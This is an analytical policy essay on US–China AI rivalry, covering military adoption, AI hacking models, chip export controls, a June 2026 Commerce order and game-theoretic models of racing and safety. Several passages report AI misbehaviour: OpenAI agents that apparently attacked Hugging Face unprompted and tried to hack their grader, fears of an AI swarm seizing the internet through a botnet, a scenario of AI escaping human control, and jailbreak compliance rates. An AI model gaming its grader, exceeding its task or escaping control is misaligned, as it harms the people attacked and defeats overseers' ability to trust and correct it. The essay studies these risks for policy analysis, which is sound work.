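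Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, considers China's newest effort to integrate the civilian and military sectors opaque and "still in its infancy", but sees growing evidence that the country's defence industry is working at a wartime pace. Experts disagree about the PLA. At one end of the debate, according to Tirk (2026) in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, some believe that it cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems, or that its overriding purpose of keeping the Communist Party in power holds it back. If they are right, faster procurement would help the PLA only a little, since a general who worries about political loyalty may be slow to let junior officers act on a machine's advice.

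The United States has better links to the leading AI companies, but its forces may still be slow to buy. CSIS presents Ukraine's drone programme as a lesson for Americans, which suggests that the Pentagon doesn't yet work that way. The evidence does not support Amodei's expectation that China would get more military use out of equally good models, but it is too limited to show the opposite.

### Hacking needs little integration

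"Weeks, not years" is plausible for finding software vulnerabilities, the one item on Anthropic's list that needs almost no new equipment. A government hacking unit already has computers, targets and people who understand software. When a better model appears, the unit can start using it about as quickly as programmers at an AI company would. Its staff still need approval for operations and a way to use what they find, but neither requirement is new.

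Ding's theory is also weakest here, because it explains how a technology spreads across a large organisation or economy, and hacking doesn't require that spread. A few hundred skilled people might do serious damage to another country's infrastructure even if the rest of their military has barely adopted the technology. Ding more or less acknowledged this limit when he told the Senate in 2023 that his testimony had "less bearing" on military power, where it might be right to give priority to which country innovates first. That is close to Anthropic's position. His 2026 reply is less careful and applies the slow timetable to both economic and military systems.

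Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find vulnerabilities and combine them without human help. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people still sharpening their swords. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and gained another way into critical American infrastructure.

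China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities offer only limited support for this. According to the study that Ding quotes in ChinAI, the rules are vague about whom they cover and set no minimum severity, so a model that finds thousands of minor faults could overwhelm the ministry with reports. The study also found that Chinese researchers still contribute to disclosing vulnerabilities.

These rules cover software flaws, but Anthropic is worried about access to the model. A model would stay useful longer than a list of flaws, because it can keep finding new ones as software makers fix the old ones. Beijing could probably get the model by asking for it, so Anthropic's point about first access doesn't depend on the rules.

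### Attackers and defenders

First access would matter most if better models help attackers more than defenders, but Ding isn't convinced that they do. He cites an account by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, of its work with Mythos Preview. He reads it as showing that the model was a wake-up call, but also that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly secure.

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code, can test a product before releasing it, and can fix a flaw for every customer at once. If it gets a new model months before attackers do, it can fix many of the flaws they would have found. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first for roughly this purpose. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, so the partners had limited time to make these fixes.

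But Mozilla is an unusually favourable case because it has expert staff and can send updates to most of its users automatically. A hospital or water company may depend on old equipment whose maker no longer exists, and may have to check that a security fix won't interrupt its service before installing it. An attacker can use any flaw that remains unfixed.

According to Ding's own theory, large organisations are slow to adopt new technology because they have to change how they work. Most defenders of a country's infrastructure are large organisations, while attackers can be small teams with few such obstacles. Even if AI eventually favours defence, attackers could have the advantage for several years while utilities and hospitals catch up. During that time, a six-month American lead would protect Firefox much better than it would protect a rural hospital.

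## How policy advice changes with the assumptions

The US government has to decide how much effort to put into extending the American lead in AI and how much into helping hospitals and other institutions use the AI already available to them. Policy papers give confident but contradictory advice on this because they rest on different assumptions about when AI will matter, how easily China can copy it, and which country will use it better.

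### What the main papers assume

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to automate AI research and lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the results. He therefore wanted AI companies to tighten security drastically and expected the American government to eventually take over the work.

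*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, has dates similar to Aschenbrenner's and also includes espionage, with China stealing the weights of the leading American model. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI escapes human control. In the other, the Americans slow down and pool their companies' computing power. *AI 2027* states that even the second ending is not a recommendation. Aschenbrenner is more confident that people could keep superintelligence under control while racing to build it, so an early arrival date alone isn't enough to decide whether a government should speed up.

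*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project, by hacking its data centres or even bombing them, rather than let the rival become dominant. They want both countries to treat this threat as a deterrent, which means the kind of crash programme that Aschenbrenner expected would risk provoking an attack. Critics object that neither government may know how close the other is to dominance, so either could strike too early or too late. JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), points to an alternative from RAND called a "rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI projects harder to disrupt and prepare to limit the harm if a rival gained a military advantage first.

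The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives no date for AGI. It calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and better enforcement of chip controls. It also has a chapter on adoption, which treats slow adoption by large American organisations as a serious obstacle and proposes places where companies could test AI under looser rules. JPMorganChase's description of the plan as a bet on "speed and breakthrough capability" leaves out this chapter.

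Exporting American AI widely had critics before the plan came out. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) warned that chips sent to the Gulf states or Malaysia would leak to China. He also rejected the argument that Washington should lift the controls because Chinese companies compete well despite them, replying that those companies would do even better without the controls. In a comment under the post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, accused him of "jumping down the slippery slope", which means treating a bad outcome as inevitable and then getting annoyed with people who don't hurry towards it. Ngo gave *Situational Awareness* as another example.

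Other papers put adopting AI ahead of advancing the frontier. They include *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society. JPMorganChase's report, which advises the bank's corporate clients, makes a similar case.

| Paper | When AI becomes decisive | Can China copy it? | Who uses AI better? | Main advice | Main objection |
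|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Around 2027–2030 | Easily, by theft, unless companies tighten security | Hardly discussed | Lock down the companies, prepare a government project and stay ahead | Expecting a race helps to cause one (Ngo) |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | No fixed date | Yes, by theft | Hardly discussed | Deter any bid for dominance and keep chips from terrorists | Neither side may know when to strike |
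| *AI 2027* (2025) | 2027, in the scenario | Yes, by theft | Not central | None; a warning about racing | Benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work (Naam) |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | No date | Partly, through gaps in the controls | Worried that American organisations are slow | Deregulate, build and export | Exported chips leak to China (Zvi, on the same idea) |
| *2028*, Anthropic (2026) | 2028 | Yes, until Washington closes the loopholes | Possibly China | Tighten the controls this year | Technologies take longer to have an effect (Ding) |
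| Stimson Center (2026) | No date | A model near the frontier is good enough | China | Win public trust, then deploy widely | China is poor at adoption (Ding) |
| Asia Society (2026) | No finish line | Easily | China | Narrow the controls and talk about safety | It gives up the lead in computing power (Zvi, on similar arguments) |
| JPMorganChase (2026) | Uncertain | Fairly easily | China tries harder | Companies should watch seven areas, from energy to finance | China is poor at adoption (Ding) |

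Some people have argued for both sides. In spring 2025, soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, its co-author Schmidt wrote in the New York Times with Selina Xu that "those who adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest win", and that China had a real edge in doing so.

### The adoption papers also assume a Chinese advantage

Klaassen and McDonald write that China "may be years ahead" in deploying AI and in public trust. Their evidence includes 18 fully automated port terminals, DeepSeek's use in 260 hospitals, and more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined (true of new installations, of which Graylin puts China's share at 54%). They cite an estimate that only 40% of American and European firms have integrated AI into their work, but give no such figure for Chinese firms, so they are comparing China's best examples with the West's average. They also describe a hospital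 at Tsinghua University where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy, but in the university's published research the patients were simulated too.

Graylin is similarly confident about Chinese deployment. He points to more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and 700 million downloads of Qwen, but neither number measures whether Chinese firms produce more per hour than they used to. JPMorganChase is more careful. It thinks the United States still has a meaningful overall lead, and it cites estimates that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. But it expects faster diffusion to multiply China's advantages.

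Klaassen and McDonald, like JPMorganChase, cite Ding's theory that widespread use matters more than invention, but leave out his finding that China is worse than the United States at getting technology widely used. Anthropic also assumes that China is better at adoption, but concludes that the United States must keep Chinese models well behind, whereas Klaassen and McDonald conclude that the United States must get better at adoption itself.

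If the assumption is wrong, Anthropic's case is weakened more than the case for spreading AI use, because a government that helps its hospitals use AI improves them whatever China does. Ding has written a national strategy for spreading AI in America, although he thinks America is already ahead.

Graylin's best argument doesn't depend on a Chinese advantage either. He says that approving a model for secret military work in the United States can take more than twelve months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old Claude model. If so, the approval delay can be more than twice as long as a six-month lead. Faster testing would get newer models to American officers sooner than a longer lead would. His claim that Chinese agencies have far fewer delays is less convincing, because he gives no figures for those delays.

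He also compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. In his version, superintelligence is the stag and practical uses of AI are the hares. The United States is hunting the stag alone and will go hungry, while China collects the hares. The comparison holds only if no country can build superintelligence by itself. But American companies might well build it without Chinese help, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic are worried because they think one country could.

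Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which gives him experience but also a stake in open trade. He makes at least one clear mistake when he writes that neither country's July 2025 AI plan mentions the other. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, try to make such assumptions explicit. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the government. Their essay appeared in Foreign Affairs, and the website Kritik Bakış has reprinted it. They ask three questions:

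1. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time and stay "bounded and jagged" (very good at some things and poor at others)?
2. Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
3. Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on use and planning to imitate?

Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds:

| AI progress | Copying | China | Washington's main task | Export controls |
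|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project, and seek mutual restraint | As strict as it can enforce |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead responsibly; it can afford to slow down | Not specified |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Harden the country against attacks while keeping up | Useful for buying time, useless if China has its own chips |
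| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short window to build defences | Not specified |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily in research and spread AI at home and abroad | Still valuable |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into medicines, education and new industry | Not specified |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps as open models | Of less benefit, possibly harmful |
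| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the world's default | Not specified |

Sullivan and Feldman list several priorities that make sense in most of these worlds: computing power and the energy to run it, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing and robotics, management of AI's risks, wider use of American systems, and alliances. A power station or a good engineer is useful even if superintelligence never comes. Strict export controls are not on the list because their value varies so much between worlds.

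They advise the government to choose the world it considers most likely, test each policy against it, and then prepare for the worst worlds even if they are improbable. They also ask which policies a government can reverse. Decisions about chip controls are hard to reverse fully. Washington can lift the controls in a day, but it can't close the factories that China built while they were in force, and if it allows sales, it can't take back the chips already sold.

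The grid helps explain why two papers can start from the same question about speed and give opposite advice. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) supports looser controls on the grounds that progress has slowed. In *Diffuse and Democratize* (2026), Masoud, a student fellow at Georgetown University, thinks control of chips matters most when progress is slow. Masoud assumes that progress is slow and copying is hard, so whoever owns the computing power keeps an advantage for years. Brookings also assumes slow progress, but expects Chinese companies to copy easily. The two papers disagree about copying at least as much as about speed.

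Another problem with Brookings' argument is that it relied on the claim, made in February 2026, that AI "seems to have hit a wall". METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Even slow progress would not have been enough to support Brookings' conclusion, because the grid shows that export controls are still valuable when AI is bounded if copying is hard and China is racing. The argument therefore also depends on Brookings' other evidence, that Zhipu had trained a good model entirely on Chinese chips and that cheap Chinese models were popular.

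A month before the essay appeared, Sullivan called Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China "nuts". Such a firm view is consistent with his advice to plan for eight worlds, since that includes guarding against the worst one. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called transformative AI within a couple of years "a distinct possibility", though not inevitable, and wanted to plan for it.

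Outsiders can't easily judge whether China is racing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that it isn't, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200 even though it was better than any Chinese chip they could get. But a country in a ten-year race might well refuse the chip to help its own chipmakers. Since a country in a sprint would have taken the chip, the refusal shows that Beijing doesn't expect the next two years to be decisive, but Beijing may still be interested in the frontier. Even if China isn't racing now, Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence first.

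The grid leaves out how long AI takes to affect the economy and the armed forces, although this is the biggest disagreement between Anthropic and Ding. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise says AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, and that superintelligence is possible in three to five years if present trends hold. For export controls, when AI starts to affect the economy and the armed forces could matter more than when it arrives.

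### Export controls and the year AI starts to matter

Ding's objection in ChinAI is that the benefits of chip controls come early and the drawbacks late. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that:

- AI starts to affect national power in year T, counted from now.
- From then on, the controls bring a benefit of B a year, until China makes enough good chips of its own in year S.
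- After that they cost C a year until year H, because American companies have lost Chinese customers and face Chinese competitors that the controls helped to create.

If T comes before S, the controls are worth:

net value = B(S − T) − C(H − S)

Let B be 10, S be 6 and H be 15. China would then have its own chips in about 2032, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for weak enforcement. The benefits and costs are made up.

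| AI starts to matter in year | Net value if C = 4 | Net value if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 41 |
| 2 | 4 | 31 |
| 3 | −6 | 21 |
| 5 | −26 | 1 |
| 6 or later | −36 | −9 |

The controls are worthwhile only if AI starts to matter within 2.4 years at the higher cost, or within 5.1 years at the lower one. They are worthwhile at either cost under Anthropic's forecast of 2028, and a mistake at either cost under Ding's forecast of ten years or more. Two people who agree on everything about chips could therefore disagree about the policy because they expect AI to matter at different times.

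Nobody knows T, but a government can assign probabilities to it. Suppose AI will start to matter in either year 1 or year 10. If C, the later costs, is 4, the controls are worth having only if the probability of the early date is above 72%. If C is 1, the threshold falls to 18%. Someone who doubts Anthropic's date can therefore still support the controls if the later costs are small. Those costs have been studied much less than the date.

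The model leaves out several things, some of which support Anthropic's position. It assumes that the benefit ends when China has its own chips, but if AI speeds up AI research, a country that leads in year 2 might still be gaining from that lead in year 20. The model also treats all of China's later success in chips as a result of the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing was trying to build its own industry long before the controls. If China would have succeeded by year 8 without them, the controls are responsible for only two years of harm, and even with C at 4 their benefit outweighs that harm as long as AI starts to matter within 5.2 years.

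Other omitted factors support Ding's position. A chip that China can't buy today affects the models its companies finish a year or two from now, so new controls can do little if T comes very early. If they take two years to work, their value in the top row of the table falls from 14 to 4. The controls may also do harm before year S by reducing Nvidia's sales and worsening relations with Beijing.

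The controls can also change S. A ban on chips gives Huawei customers and may bring S forward, while a ban on chipmaking machines pushes it back. If stricter rules on machines moved S from 6 to 9 and nothing else changed, the controls would be worthwhile for any T below 6.6, compared with 2.4 before. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of control separately.

T also differs between uses of AI. AI already matters in hacking, may matter in some weapons within a few years, and may need more than a decade to change the whole economy. A government would have to estimate the benefit for each use and add them up. The case for controls is then strongest where a small group can use a new model immediately.

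### The order of June 2026

A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 tried to restrict access to the models themselves, barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States". Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone that night.

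Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require one company to get a licence without publishing a general rule. The letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

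The stated worry was a possible jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards that stop the models from helping hackers. An anonymous senior official, speaking for one side of the dispute, told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to deal with the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If the safeguards had failed, the government had a reasonable motive for acting fast. But a ban on foreigners was a strange remedy, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak too.

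The order could also have kept many of Anthropic's engineers from using the company's own product. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American developers at up to 70%, though the order would not have affected those who are U.S. citizens. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed systems to check users' nationality.

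Critics such as Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and firms learned they could lose access to an American model overnight, and that lifting the order would not restore their trust. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a product "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted more independence.

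The claim that none of this was coincidence is overstated. Training a model with 744 billion parameters takes much longer than a day, so the order influenced at most GLM-5.2's release date and advertising. Chinese open-weight models had reportedly reached about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and the figure doesn't show how many left because of the order. Better evidence would be foreign banks or governments that cancelled American contracts and gave the order as the reason.

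In his CSIS column, Reinsch treats the order as another case of strict controls driving buyers away. He compares the contest to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and he prefers running faster. That preference is easier to defend for commercial competition than for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

The same reasoning about dates applies here, over a much shorter period. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so even a permanent ban would have delayed foreign attackers by only about half a year. With the invented numbers above, half a year of benefit is worth 5, and a loss of trust that does 4 a year of harm would cancel it out in 15 months. The half-year would be worth more if banks and utilities used it to find and fix their weaknesses. But the order also took the models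 away from foreign defenders, and until the government lifted it on 30 June, Anthropic's American customers had reason to worry about their access too.

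## Whether a lead over China would make it safe to slow down

Anthropic wants a longer American lead partly for safety. It argues in its 2028 paper that if Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules.

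The paper adds evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But American developers were in the same race and close to one another, so these figures don't show that a close race causes developers to take fewer precautions.

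### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow the improvement of AI models. One is that progress has been much faster since the summer, because AI increasingly helps build its successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

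Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk.

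Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed limit on the pace of AI development would tend to keep the leader in front. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also welcomed the proposal, and their companies have less to gain from keeping the current ranking.

### A model of the race

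The idea that a lead buys safety has some mathematical support. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
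- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will give up the chase as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

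s = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%. Doubling the lead brings the risk down to zero, and so does halving the enmity.

The formulas also show how the number of teams and their knowledge affect the average risk. These are the results when μ is 2, so that capability can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
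|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut corners. The last row fits the United States and China best, since outsiders test both countries' models and publish the scores.

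In ChinAI, Ding cites this paper against Anthropic, which is strange because the paper's model supports Anthropic's claim about the size of the lead. The passage he quotes is about the number of teams, and says that extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability.

A better objection would have been that chip controls are likely to increase enmity. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8. If the controls lengthen the United States' lead by half, to 0.6, but raise enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.75, which makes the world slightly less safe despite the longer lead.

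### What the model leaves out

The biggest problem for Anthropic's argument is that the lead in the formula is over the next team, whatever its nationality. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI. If Chinese developers were two years behind, the American companies would still be close together, and the model would still predict that they cut corners on safety. A long lead over China would therefore do little for safety without Amodei's second step, an agreement between the American companies. Such an agreement would require a waiver from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

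Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the follower sensibly gives up when it is too far behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race that unfolds over time. They find that a follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile follower that is fairly close will use it even while behind, and the shared risk falls if that follower catches up. If China is that kind of follower, a lead of six months might be more dangerous than either parity or a lead of several years, and extending it to nine months might not improve safety.

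In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider superintelligence and allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Depending on the other numbers, both countries race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races (which they call "Subversion").

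An invented example shows how this can happen. In it, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both countries pause, the follower has a 20% chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.2. If it races alone, its chance of winning rises to 30%, but there is a 15% chance that its victory brings a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is more than 0.2 if C is below about 1.2, so a follower that isn't very afraid of a catastrophe will race. The leader is still better off pausing, because it will probably win and doesn't want to add to the risk.

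The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China won't stop and tries to shut China out with export controls. The newspaper argues that greater Chinese fear of a catastrophe ends Subversion, but a smaller supply of chips does not. In the example, either change would end it. If a longer American lead meant that racing raised China's chances only from 10% to 11%, racing would not be worth a 15% risk, however little China feared a catastrophe.

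The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of researchers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model is more useful for showing what the disagreement depends on than for predicting what the Chinese government will do.

### If American companies slowed down

According to an analysis in ChinaTalk, if American AI developers slowed down, Chinese developers would slow down too, because part of their progress comes from following American developers closely and they would have less to borrow. Many people assume instead that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed and soon take the lead. The analysis concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without an agreement with China.

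A limit on inputs, such as the computing power for research or the use of AI to automate it, slows the growth of capabilities. It would cost some of the lead, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. The earlier estimate of a 13-month lead from a 16-fold advantage, of which Chinese developers recover about half by borrowing, makes it possible to check this:

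| Research compute that American companies keep | Advantage | Lead without borrowing | Lead if borrowing recovers half | Lead if borrowing always saves 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.7 months | 4.9 months | 3.2 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | None |

These are long-run figures, and the lead would take time to shrink. The conclusion holds in every column even if research compute is halved. A deeper cut is safe only if borrowing becomes less valuable as the lead shrinks. That is plausible, since a developer that has caught up has nothing left to copy, but a slower leader also gives followers more time to learn all they can from the models already released.

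The kind of limit also matters. The table assumes that American compute keeps growing at the same rate as Chinese compute. If Washington froze it at today's level and Chinese compute doubled every year, a 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years.

Limits on automated research could be riskier. If AI doubled the speed of research, and American companies gave it up while Chinese companies began to use it, the Chinese companies would gain a month on their American rivals every month and could close a six-month gap in half a year. Their weaker models and shortage of chips make such a large speed-up unlikely at first, but slowing down alone would be most dangerous in this case.

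The other policy is to delay releases. Companies would keep building better models but test them for longer before selling them. Chinese developers would then have to wait longer for new models to distil, so the American lead might grow if unreleased models are counted. If companies held models back for an extra six months and this delayed Chinese developers by only three, the American lead would shrink by three months among models on sale but grow by three months among all models built.

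But a longer delay before release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. It would help against criminals who misuse a new model, but would do little about the dangers that worry Amodei most, which can arise before release. Recursive self-improvement happens inside the companies, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Hospitals and banks would also have to wait longer for better models, including those that could find flaws in their software.

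Anthropic's campaign against distillation complicates both policies. If it succeeds completely, the United States starts with a longer lead but loses more of it by slowing down, because a China that can't copy American models is less affected by what American companies do. In the table, halving research compute shortens the lead by 3.3 months without borrowing and by 1.6 months if borrowing recovers half of that loss.

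In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different numbers. He thinks America's real advantage is its compute, nine times China's, which would let it run about nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. American developers could set their research compute at, say, twice China's and use the rest for safety and customers. He adds that working more slowly might lose no time at all, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

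Parrack puts a leading American company's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese one, much less than ChinaTalk's 16 times, and says this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. At that ratio, the calculation behind the table gives a six-month lead before any borrowing, and halving the American company's compute would cut the lead to less than three months. His plan also requires American officials to know how much compute Chinese companies use for research, which they would have to estimate without seeing the rented and smuggled chips.

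### How large a lead would be enough?

People in Washington told Qian that the United States needs tighter export controls so that it can get further ahead and feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She writes that, judging by the policies, the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". No lead can meet that condition, because any lead could be larger.

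She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. In her view, the other signs people take as proof that China is catching up, such as its electricity supply, would make little difference during a slowdown. A larger US lead won't remove the fear of China catching up if that fear doesn't depend on the measured gap.

Amodei writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, and he would like an extra year or two. With a lead of about six months, by his own reasoning, they can't slow down that much without falling behind unless China slows down too. Even if the United States achieved the 12 to 24 month lead in Anthropic's good scenario, a slowdown of a year or two would use it up and leave the country in the close race that Anthropic fears. To slow down that much and still be a year ahead, the United States would need a lead of two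 or three years.

Anthropic's best reply is that the threat is real and the size of the US lead is uncertain. Beijing already uses AI for repression and hacking, and a mistake about the lead or a theft of model weights might be hard to reverse. A government can reasonably seek a larger lead than it thinks it needs, as an engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge will carry builds it stronger than the estimate requires.

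That is a good reason to want a margin, but its supporters also have to say how large it should be. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, asks which capabilities the lead should cover, and for how long. Washington could answer with a rule. For example, companies could be required to limit research compute as long as the best Chinese model is at least four months behind on agreed tests, and allowed to lift the limit if the gap shrinks. Four months may be the wrong number, but people could debate it and tell when the condition had been met.

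### Safety rules as a handicap

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead. The belief makes sense only if the extra speed creates a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers down, and if the lead adds more security than dropping the rules removes. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and argues that when each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls.

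His weakest argument is that a lead would not last, because it relies on a percentage gap in test scores that shrank from nine to two, while the gap in months has stayed at around half a year since 2025. His evidence that good rules can help innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

The point about security is much stronger. A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is dangerous to Americans whichever country built it, and a six-month lead doesn't protect them from an American company's mistake. Anthropic would agree with much of this, since it wants both domestic regulation and a lead over China. Abiri's criticism applies better to politicians such as Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

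### Chip controls and an agreement with China

Amodei's third step needs Beijing's cooperation, while his plan for keeping the lead restricts Beijing's access to chips. Anthropic believes that a large lead gives the United States more influence over Chinese safety practices. Ding replies that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, although he allows that they might still be worthwhile. He is especially concerned about on-chip verification, in which chips would help inspectors check how a country uses them. This would be harder to set up if the controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, whose design Washington cannot influence.

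Theory doesn't clearly favour a large lead here either. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that when the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Anthropic offers China very little in exchange for restraint, and wants to stop even the sharing that happens now.

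Tone may also affect cooperation. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The study didn't cover political leaders, who regularly negotiate with governments they dislike.

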